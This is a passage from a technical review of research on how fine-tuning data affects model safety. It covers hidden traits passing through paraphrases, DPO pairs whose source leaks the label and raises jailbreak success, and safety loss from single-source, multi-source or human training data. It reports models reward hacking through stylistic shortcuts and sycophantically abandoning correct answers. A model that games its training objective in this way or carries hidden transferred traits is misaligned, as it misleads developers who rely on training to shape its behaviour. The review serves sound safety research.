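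The paraphraser must also differ from the target in some way, or there is nothing to transfer. A developer who uses an unmodified copy of the target's starting model, without a system prompt, is replicating the neutral control, where most of the changes were small. The risk arises when the paraphraser is a modified version of that model, such as an earlier fine-tuned version with an undiscovered fault or a version with a system prompt that assigns it a character.

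Developers may use such system prompts to randomize style, for example by asking one model to write as an impatient manager and then as a cheerful colleague. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a character can transfer between models, just as a preference for an animal can. They told a Qwen model that it was a pirate, had it continue number sequences, and trained another copy on the numbers. The copy then described its typical day as "plundering, drinking, map-reading". The effects of many different characters might cancel out, but a single character that affects all the refusals could leave a trace in the target model.

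### Whether a paraphraser from another family would do the same

Cloud and colleagues trained models on number sequences generated by other models, testing only preferences for animals that both models could transmit to copies of themselves. Among four OpenAI models, preferences passed between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, in both directions. The researchers cite an interview in which an OpenAI developer said that these two models share their starting weights, whereas GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano do not. Transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B was not reliable either.

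Model family is therefore an imperfect guide to this risk. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano have the same developer and nearly the same name, yet no preference reliably passed between them. Conversely, two models with different origins might be similar enough for preferences to pass. In tests with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that transfer also worked when the target's starting point matched the generator's behaviour rather than its weights. They suggest that imitation, which is common in the industry, could have the same effect in language models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reportedly learned from Claude's output, so they would be obvious candidates for testing this with Claude as the paraphraser. It is unknown whether their training brought them close enough to Claude.

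Traits may also transfer between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Gisler and colleagues cite a 2025 blog post by Draganov and colleagues, who found transfer between different base models through answers to general instructions. But some associations with the trait remained in the filtered text, so the target model may have learned from readable hints. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites 2026 work by Draganov and colleagues as evidence that transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aden-Ali and colleagues transmitted a trait across architectures with natural-language data and suspected that earlier attempts failed partly because they used numbers.

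These results have two possible explanations. Text may have more room than numbers for faint hints about the trait, which any model can pick up, or it may contain patterns that mean nothing to a reader but affect many models alike. Strict filtering should stop the transfer between families only if the first explanation is right. Gisler and colleagues filtered strictly, but they used GPT-4.1 nano both as the paraphraser and as the model trained on the paraphrases. The missing experiment is to repeat their procedure with a dolphin-loving Llama or Qwen model as the paraphraser.

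### A steering vector or a side effect of LoRA

Two explanations from 2026 lead to different advice about the paraphraser. Blank and colleagues argue that the target learns a steering vector, which is a fixed direction that, when added to a model's internal activations, changes its behaviour. They measured how the system prompt shifts the generator's activations on average and how training shifts the target's:

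$$v_G = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the activations before and after training, $x$ is a prompt, and $s$ is the system prompt. As training on the numbers went on, $v_T$ aligned more closely with $v_G$. When the researchers removed $v_G$ from the generator's activations while it wrote the data, the target acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the shift along $v_T$ in a trained target, more than half of the trait disappeared. They also used paraphrases to transfer a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, and a single direction again accounted for much of the transfer.

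This explanation predicts that a paraphraser from another family would mostly not pass on a hidden trait. A steering vector has some effects that any reader could notice, such as more mentions of tigers, and others that are specific to one model. Filtering removes the noticeable effects. The model-specific effects help a copy of the same model reconstruct the vector, but they should have little influence on a model that represents tigers differently.

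The researchers checked this without training a model from one family on another family's text. They steered a Qwen model and an OLMo model, each with its own vector for a trait, and measured whether steering improved each model's predictions of text that either model had written with the same trait. Steering reliably improved each model's predictions of its own text. Steering OLMo worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers and did not affect how well it predicted Qwen's unfiltered prose. Predictions improved in every case between two OLMo models with different later training. A paraphraser from the target model's family may therefore be riskier than one from a different family.

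Nief and colleagues give more weight to the training method. In their experiments with number sequences, the effect was weak at very low LoRA ranks, grew with rank, and then shrank again. Qwen's acquired preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and its preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect vanished when they trained all of Qwen's weights instead, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Nief and colleagues conclude that a low-rank adapter sometimes reproduces the generator's number frequencies through a correction that also happens to change the preference.

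Gisler and colleagues didn't test paraphrasers or generators from other families, so any prediction about them is an inference. The coincidental link between numbers and preferences presumably depends on weights that the generator and the target share, which would again make another family's paraphraser safer. But if the training method is the main cause, a developer could also avoid the problem by training all the weights, even with the target's own model as the paraphraser. Their results can't show whether the training method is the main cause, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

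The system prompt also made a large difference. One Qwen model, trained at rank 32 with its default system prompt, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, 12.9% under an empty prompt and 19.9% under one that called it ChatGPT. But an agent often keeps the same system prompt in training and in use, so this sensitivity offers little protection. It may also hide the problem from a developer who tests the agent under a different prompt.

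Vo and colleagues gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and had it write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy on those numbers, had it write numbers for the next copy, and continued for ten generations. The first copy mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. With an empty system prompt, the tenth never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt. Adding that shift to the original model, also with an empty system prompt, made it talk about owls. The researchers had chosen two of their three chains because the generators produced plenty of usable numbers, so the preference might fade faster in other chains. Even so, a developer who has each version of a model reword the training data for the next should not expect a hidden trait to disappear quickly.

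### Choosing a paraphraser and checking the result

On this evidence, the paraphraser should not share its starting weights with the target, particularly if it rewords the responses. It should also come from a different family than the generator, so that its wording differs, and than the model held out for testing. For example, a Llama generator, a Gemma paraphraser, a Mistral target and a held-out Qwen model use four families. Adding a second paraphraser, so that the data doesn't all take on one new style, would require a fifth unless one family fills two of these roles.

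A developer can't tell from the held-out gap whether the choice of paraphraser worked. Suppose the target fails on 5% of improper requests from seen families and 25% from unseen ones, and that rewording the refusals passes on an inclination to help other agents. If this adds four points to both rates, they become 9% and 29%, and the gap is still 20 points. A better check, based on Gisler and colleagues' control, is to have two paraphrasers reword the same examples, train one target on each version, and compare the targets' failure rates rather than their gaps.

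Such a comparison should cover more than the behaviour the developer is worried about. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained models on output from generators with a stated favourite, such as a colour or a city, and measured how much more likely each of 30 possible answers became. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the generator's favourite. For example, a generator that preferred emerald could make the target favour green. If safety traits behave similarly, a paraphraser that is too willing to shut down processes for other agents might make the target too willing to share passwords with them.

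A developer can also try to recover a hidden system prompt from the training data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts look for the prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data. With number sequences from Qwen, their method found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes succeeded even with data from which the target had learned no preference, and the target did learn the preference after some changes to the training method. So a target's good behavior after one training run doesn't prove that its data carry no hidden preference. The search requires the model's weights, which a developer has if the paraphraser is a version of its own target.

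All the paraphrase results here concern favourite animals, a convenient substitute for safety traits. Gisler and colleagues think paraphrases could plausibly transmit misalignment too, because numbers and mathematics solutions did. But a tendency to refuse or comply with another agent depends on the situation in a way that a favourite animal does not, and Blank and colleagues found that system prompts did not transfer when a single steering vector could not reproduce their effect.

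## Preference data from several models and the rise in successful jailbreaks

Supervised fine-tuning uses only responses that the target model should copy, while preference training also uses responses it should avoid. Each training example is a preference pair (a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response), and the target learns from the difference between the two responses. If different models wrote the two responses, that difference includes the difference between the models' signatures. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that safety training on some pairs of this kind left models far more likely to answer harmful requests than training on pairs of their own responses did.

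### How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on preference pairs. It uses two copies of a model. The reference copy stays fixed and is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) notes. The other copy is the target, whose weights change to reduce the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

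Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target, with weights $\theta$, gives the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is that probability for the reference copy. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs. With a smaller $\beta$, the target has to move further from the reference copy to reach the same loss.

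The margin $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$. Before training, the two copies agree, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 30, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.007. These changes are totals over whole responses, so the change per token is much smaller. If each response has 100 tokens, the average token becomes about 22% more probable in the chosen response and about 26% less probable in the rejected one.

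The loss contains no term for harm and falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever distinguishes the two. A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and drops from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the target model has found an easy way to tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones, the pairs therefore have little further effect on its weights.

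### Seven ways to build the pairs

Wang and colleagues trained six target models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then applied DPO with 10,000 preference pairs. The prompts came from the same part of SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and only the responses and the way of labelling them changed.

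In three of the methods, the rejected response was always the target's own, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or SafeRLHF itself, depending on the method. In two others, a reward model (a model that scores responses) picked the best and worst responses from a pool. One pool held responses from all six targets, and the other added responses from GPT-4o and four larger models. The sixth method used SafeRLHF's original pairs with their human labels. In the seventh, the target wrote several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst.

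The researchers measured the attack success rate by giving each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's preferred response over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |
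| GPT-4o over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Best and worst from six models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Best and worst of own responses | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |

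Every target model had its lowest rate of successful jailbreaks after training on its own responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 16% of the requests harmfully after this training, compared with 56% when GPT-4o had written all the chosen responses. The researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, and reported the same pattern.

The two rows that involve people's choices provide little evidence about human-written anchors. According to Wang and colleagues, several versions of the Alpaca model generated SafeRLHF's responses. People only judged those responses, so the human-labelled pairs are another example of data from several models.

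For each target model, the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning varied by at most two points across the seven methods. But the researchers tested separate copies trained on pairs built from general prompts, so these scores aren't evidence that the safety-trained copies kept their abilities. Scores on individual benchmarks also varied more than the averages. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 50% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. After training on the original dataset, it scored 47% and 39% respectively.

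### When the source gives away the label

Wang and colleagues attribute the high attack success rates to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training objective without learning what it was supposed to teach. Source-label leakage is the flaw that allows this.

In the running example, suppose a developer has 10,000 requests to shut down another team's process. GPT-4o writes the chosen reply to each request, which refuses, and an earlier version of the target model writes the rejected reply, which agrees. The rule "prefer GPT-4o's style" then picks the right reply in every pair, although it doesn't depend on whether the reply refuses. The target model could therefore reduce its loss by adopting GPT-4o's style while still agreeing to the shutdown.

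Now suppose GPT-4o writes the chosen reply in 5,000 pairs and the rejected reply in the other 5,000, and the target model writes the other reply in each pair. The style rule then picks the chosen reply in only 5,000 pairs, which is no better than chance. A rule that prefers replies refusing to shut down other people's processes still picks the chosen reply in all 10,000, so the target has to learn something like it to reach a low loss.

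Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe what DPO learns under a fixed pairing. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model writes $y$. The reward is high for anything that $C$ writes much more often than $R$ does.

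In an invented example, GPT-4o uses a polite opening in 60% of its replies and refuses in 95%. The target uses that opening in 1% of its replies and refuses in 70%. In both models, the opening and the refusal are independent. A reply that has the opening and agrees to the shutdown gets a reward of $\log\frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.30} = 2.3$. A reply that lacks the opening and refuses gets $\log\frac{0.40 \times 0.95}{0.99 \times 0.70} = -0.6$. The wrong reply gets the higher reward, even though GPT-4o refuses more often than the target, because the models differ more in their openings than in their refusals. If both models supplied chosen and rejected replies equally often, the opening would be equally common among chosen and rejected replies and would add nothing to the reward.

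### Training loss, separability and three failed repairs

The training curves fit this explanation. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, whereas it started high and declined slowly when both the chosen and rejected responses came from the target model. The pairs with the lowest loss produced some of the least safe models.

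Wang and colleagues also measured the linear separability of chosen and rejected responses, which is how well a classifier can tell them apart using a weighted sum of each text's features and a single cut-off. When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the classifier scored nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when the target model had written both the chosen and the rejected responses.

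Across all six targets and seven methods, however, the attack success rate was lowest with moderately separable pairs rather than the least separable ones. The researchers suggest that when the responses in a pair are almost impossible to tell apart, they may differ too little in safety for the model to learn from them, or some labels may contradict others.

Neither measurement identifies the feature that the target used. Refusals are easy to recognise, often from a single phrase, so pairs of GPT-4o refusals and harmful answers would also be separable. A target that learned to refuse could also reach a low loss quickly. The evidence for a shortcut is the combination of a very low loss and a high attack success rate.

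The researchers then tried to remove three possible shortcuts from the pairs that contrasted SafeRLHF's preferred responses with the target model's own. They matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, deleted stray formatting such as "User:" labels and list symbols, and kept only pairs in which GPT-4 had rated both responses as equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes, 49% with matched lengths, 60% without the stray formatting and 53% with matched relevance.

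With 100 prompts, a rate near 51% has a standard error of five points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. But a repair that worked as well as changing the method would have produced a clear difference. The result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that controlling length and formatting left most of a model's signature in place. It gives a developer little reason to expect that style randomization alone would solve the problem with a fixed pairing. The researchers did not apply the repairs to the GPT-4o pairs or try all three together.

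### More models or fixed pairings

The results in *More is Less* point more strongly to the fixed pairings as the problem than to the number of models, which the title suggests. The fixed pairings each used only two sources, and their jailbreak success rates averaged between 54% and 57%, compared with 22% for the pool of eleven models. The pool also contained GPT-4o and the larger models, but a reward model decided which response to prefer, so any of the eleven could supply the chosen or the rejected one.

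Adding models to the pool did not clearly make jailbreaks more successful. Going from six models to eleven lowered the attack success rate for four of the six targets, by 12 to 15 percentage points for three of them and by one point for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate rose by four points for Llama-3.1-8B and by one for Mistral-7B-v0.1. With 100 prompts, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so both rises could easily be chance. The five added models were also more capable than the first six, so the reductions may have come from better responses instead of greater variety.

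A target's own responses have a smaller advantage over the larger pool than over a fixed pairing. The advantage over the larger pool was 15 points for Llama-2-7B, 14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 for Qwen2.5-7B, but two or three for the other three targets. All six differences favor the target's own responses, which is some evidence of a real effect, although all six targets were tested on the same 100 prompts.

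Wang and colleagues also report a cruder, keyword-based attack success rate, which looks for stock refusal phrases instead of judging the content, and the order reverses. By that measure, training on the eleven-model pool worked better than training on the target's own responses for five targets and equally well for Llama-3.1-8B. One reason may be wording. In the paper's example, a model trained on the pool replied "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", while one trained on its own responses called the instruction "not appropriate for this platform". Both refused, but a keyword list could easily miss the second refusal. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on the six-model pool, the attack success rate was 89% by keywords and 3% by GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better guide, but people should check a sample when the two measures disagree so widely.

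Another weakness of the fixed pairings, besides leakage, is that nobody checked whether the chosen response was safer than the rejected one. If the target had refused a request and GPT-4o had given a partly helpful answer, DPO would have trained the target away from its own refusal. The reward model removes many such errors and also breaks the link between source and label, so the table can't show the effect of each separately. The paper describes a version that would help, in which GPT-4o and the target both supply responses and a reward model labels them, but its full table of safety results has no row for it.

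The experiment also did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so some of the low attack success rates could come from models that refuse too much. The general benchmarks would not reveal this because they consist of factual and reasoning questions.

### The same pairs with two ways of labelling

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, came closer to isolating the effect of the label, although they measured the quality of chat answers instead of safety. For 60,000 general prompts, they took one response from a Gemma model and one from a Mistral model. They used a reward model to choose the preferred response in one dataset, but always chose the Gemma response in the other because Gemma was the stronger model overall. Both datasets contained the same responses, and about 30% of the labels differed.

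They trained small chat models on each dataset and tested them on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4's. After adjustment for answer length, Llama-3.2-1B won 14.2% of comparisons before training, 20.0% after training with the reward model's labels and 10.3% after training with fixed labels. Llama-2-7B won 12.6%, 14.1% and 13.3%, respectively. The models also scored lower with fixed labels than with the reward model's labels on the two other chat benchmarks, except that Llama-3.2-1B scored slightly higher with fixed labels on Arena-Hard.

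Huang and Goyal found consistent stylistic differences between the two sources, such as more emojis in Gemma's responses, and these differences appeared in the output of models trained with fixed labels. The changed labels were presumably also more accurate, so this experiment does not fully separate the effect of leakage from that of label quality either.

The reward model left some leakage. About 70% of the responses it chose came from Gemma, so "prefer Gemma's style" was still right in about 70% of pairs. A target that could distinguish responses only by source would learn to favour Gemma by a reward margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Under fixed labels this margin has no limit, because increasing it always lowers the loss further.

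### Why fixed pairings can still work

Developers use fixed pairings because they cost little to produce and often improve a model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every rejected one. The trained model's average score on eleven general benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on Tülu 3's own preference data, for which GPT-4o ranked responses from much stronger models, raised the average to 63.0.

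In every one of those pairs, the label could be predicted from which model wrote the response. But GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels when it judged the same responses, so the larger Qwen model's responses differed from the smaller one's mostly by being better. The two models also belong to the same family, so there is less difference in style for the target model to learn. Still, using a larger model from the same family isn't a reliable safeguard, because the larger-model pairings in the jailbreak experiment did about as badly as the ones with GPT-4o.

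A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how strongly DPO exaggerates a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. They used a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, its average rose to 81.1, although every example had fewer headings than the model's original average. When both responses had three headings, the average was 6.1. Making the responses alike in this feature therefore stopped the model from learning it, and developers who balance their sources hope to do the same for family signatures.

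A fixed pairing can bring gains but also make a model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes large improvements in mathematics and coding after DPO with responses from Qwen3-32B chosen over those from Qwen3-0.6B. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose preference data used this pairing for about half the examples. When they objected to its correct answers to factual questions, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

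Qwen3-32B gives way under such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained the model on only the response pairs from these two, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then tried 15 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' own rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

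Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because only 4% of the examples had more than one turn and the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones. Removing 60,000 of the pairs identified as most responsible did not help, although the method used to find them had worked for another unwanted behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase in successful jailbreaks, so most of the effect came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

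The other half of the Olmo data came from 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 selecting the chosen and rejected responses. Training on this half alone produced less than half the increase in successful jailbreaks that the full dataset did. Mixing sources therefore seems to have reduced the transfer of an unwanted trait here, but it did not prevent it. The researchers again attribute this to a partial leak, since responses from more capable models are chosen more often and those models also give in to jailbreaks more often.

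### Balancing sources and learning from one's own outputs

A developer can remove the remaining leak by discarding pairs. With Huang and Goyal's proportions, Gemma's response is chosen in about 42,000 of 60,000 pairs and Mistral's in 18,000. Keeping 18,000 of each kind leaves 36,000 pairs in which a response's source doesn't predict whether it was chosen. This discards 40% of the data and may change the mix of prompts, because the pairs in which Mistral's response was chosen may concern different subjects.

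For safety data, the harder part is getting bad replies from a source that usually behaves well. If GPT-4o refuses nearly every improper request, it can rarely supply the rejected reply. The developer could sample many more replies from GPT-4o or use a system prompt that tells it to comply. If the system prompt also changes the style, it creates a new cue, so the developer should use a similar prompt for the good replies.

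Another approach is to choose pairs that differ in quality but are otherwise similar. *DCRM* scores each pair by dividing the difference in reward by two measures of the distance between the responses, one based on their words and the other on their probability under the target model. Huang and Goyal sampled several responses per prompt and kept the pair with the highest score, which made the trained models better at chat. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that, in mathematical reasoning, selecting pairs with a large difference in reasoning quality allowed training on a fraction of the data without losing performance. Neither result concerns safety.

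Using only the target's own responses eliminates source-label leakage without balancing and keeps the data close to what the target would write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls such data on-policy, meaning it comes from the model in training or a recent version of it. The jailbreak results can't show whether eliminating leakage or using on-policy data matters more, because the experiment never took both responses in a pair from a single model other than the target.

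Huang and Goyal did try that with chat data. Llama-2-7B reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 22.4% when trained on pairs of its own responses, compared with 15.9% when both responses in each pair came from Gemma. For Llama-3.2-1B, the Gemma pairs did better, at 24.6% compared with 22.8%. Taking both responses from the same source may therefore be enough for some target models, while others also benefit from their own wording. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise argues that the kind of preference data a model needs changes during training.

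A target can't learn to refuse from its own responses if it never refuses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a solution for a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They used a system prompt to make the model refuse an unsafe request, then used that refusal as the chosen response and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one. They had also tried human-written refusals as the chosen responses, but the model assigned those a low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but the result is a reason for caution about human-written anchors that appear on only one side of a pair.

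A model's own responses can also be too similar to each other. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which trains models to reason about safety rules before answering, found that samples from one fine-tuned model often showed no clear distinction between good and bad reasoning. These samples resemble the least separable pairs in the jailbreak experiment, which also failed to produce the safest models.

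These experiments all changed the responses that a target learned to prefer or avoid, but none changed the source of the requests or tested the target with an unseen partner, so they don't measure a held-out gap. They do suggest that the developer in the running example could combine two of the remedies by taking requests from several families, each supplying both proper and improper ones, and having the target write both the chosen and the rejected replies.

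## One model, several models or human authors as the source of fine-tuning data

Llama-3.1-8B predicts its own writing well, other models' writing less well, and human writing worst of all. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this with perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

where $p(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model gives the $j$th token after reading the ones before it. A model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1. If it always gave four tokens an equal chance, the figure would be 4.

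All the texts answered the same set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other small models and 7.04 on answers by people. These medians correspond to typical next-token probabilities of 76%, 38% and 14%. Llama-3.1-70B's medians followed the same order, at 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers sampled the models' answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favours tokens that already have a high probability. The human answers were also much shorter, with a median of 44 tokens compared with 183 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the model had less context for its predictions. But human text was also more varied by another measure, since its vocabulary grew faster with the amount of text than that of any of the twelve models tested.

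This supports part of the case for human-written anchors, since human text gives a target model a much wider range of writing than Llama's text alone. But an unseen partner is another model, and Llama-3.1-8B's median perplexities on the other small models' text, from 2.20 for Falcon to 3.15 for Gemma, are closer to its median for its own text than to its median for human text. Perplexity also measures only how hard a text is for Llama to predict. A Qwen agent's request and a person's request might be hard to predict for different reasons, in which case training on human requests would do little to prepare the target for Qwen's.

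Training on answers from several models improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of human text, even though people had written none of the training answers. Its mean perplexity on new human answers was 8.33 before fine-tuning, 11.04 after training on its own answers and 6.88 after training on answers from four models. A developer would hope for a similar improvement on text from unseen model families, though better prediction doesn't guarantee safer behaviour.

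### What each source did to existing safeguards

The final version of Schaffelder and Gatt's study, published in July 2026, uses Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 ordinary questions and requests with human-written answers. The researchers kept a tenth of it for testing and had language models write new answers to the rest. In the single-source datasets, a Llama model wrote every answer. In the multi-source datasets, a Llama model and three models from other families each answered a quarter of the questions. The researchers made separate datasets with small, medium and large generators. The large generators were Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

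The fine-tuned models were the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, which had already had safety training. The new data was not meant to teach them to refuse anything, so the experiment measures how much of their earlier safety training remained.

The researchers tested each model on 886 plain harmful requests and on 1,120 jailbreaks, which combined each of 40 harmful requests with each of 28 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.1-70B graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 4 or 5.

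| Who wrote the training answers | 8B, plain requests | 8B, jailbreaks | 70B, plain requests | 70B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1% | 38% | 5% | 14% |
| Small Llama | 4% | 66% | 8% | 64% |
| Four small models | 2% | 59% | 2% | 40% |
| Medium Llama | not tested | not tested | 6% | 22% |
| Four medium models | not tested | not tested | 5% | 29% |
| Large Llama | not tested | not tested | 4% | 30% |
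| Four large models | not tested | not tested | 6% | 51% |
| People | 47% | 54% | 24% | 48% |

Training on one model's answers was riskier than training on four models' answers when the generators were small, but safer when they were large. The 70B model answered 51% of jailbreaks harmfully after training on answers from four large models, compared with 30% after training on Llama's alone.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times with different random seeds. After four passes through the data, it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Schaffelder and Gatt report only one result for each combination, so a seven-point difference, such as the one between 66% and 59%, is weak evidence. The differences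 of more than 20 points for the 70B model are harder to attribute to chance.

### Conflicting refusal policies

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that using several large models may have made the target less safe because the models' refusal policies conflict. Each model might handle safety consistently in its own answers, but mixing answers from four models could train the target on contradictory examples. Schaffelder and Gatt did not test this explanation. One reason to doubt it is that Dolly's questions are ordinary, so few of the answers are likely to be refusals, and the conflict would have to lie in something less obvious than refusals.

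The multi-source datasets also differ from the single-source ones in response style and in the generators' own safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. The small generators come from partly different families than the large ones, so the reversal may depend on which models were used rather than on their size. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the results to diversity alone, and propose mixing sources with roughly the same style or safety behaviour.

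The conflict would be easy to see in safety data. Suppose four models write the target's replies to the reporting agent in the running example. One might refuse outright, another might ask for the process owner's approval, and a third might shut the process down and add a warning. The target would learn several policies for the same request. A developer could avoid this by having one model write all the replies or by checking them against one written standard. Taking the requests from several model families doesn't create the same problem, because the target isn't trained to imitate requests.

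### Why human answers did so much damage

After training on human answers, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 47% of plain harmful requests, up from 1%. Training on model-written answers raised the figure to 4% at most. Fraser and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly's human answers and another on the model's own answers to the same questions. The second copy was far safer than the first and only slightly less safe than the original model. The researchers conclude that the damage comes mainly from what is new in the training text rather than from fine-tuning itself.

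In the other results, the damage did not simply grow with perplexity. The 8B model's own answers had the lowest perplexity, yet training on them was no safer than training on four models' answers and, under jailbreaks, led to more harmful answers than training on human text.

Fine-tuning on human-written data also lowered answer quality. Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama-3.1-70B grade quality from 1 to 5 without regard to harm, so a well-written refusal could score as highly as a well-written answer. On plain harmful requests, the 8B model's average quality fell from 4.95 to 2.79 after training on human answers, but stayed above 4.9 after training on model-written ones. In one case, the human-trained model answered a question about stealing from an office with 52 tips, many nearly identical, and scored 5 for harmfulness and 1 for quality.

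The researchers therefore combine the two scores. An answer falls into what they call the "danger zone" if it scores at least 4 on both, since clear and accurate instructions are usually more dangerous than garbled ones. They report what share of the zone's answers came from each version of the model, which is easy to mistake for a rate of harmful answers. Under jailbreaks, about 39.4% of all answers from the four versions of the 8B model were in the zone. Every version answered the same prompts, so the shares can be converted into rates:

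| 8B model under jailbreaks | Harmful | Harmful and well written |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38% | about 35% |
| Trained on its own answers | 66% | about 57% |
| Trained on four models' answers | 59% | about 46% |
| Trained on human answers | 54% | about 20% |

By the combined measure, fine-tuning on human data made the model less dangerous under jailbreaks than it was before fine-tuning. On plain requests, only about 34 of the human-trained model's 418 harmful answers were also well written, going by the published percentages. The model trained on its own answers produced about as many well-written harmful answers, but they made up nearly all of its harmful answers.

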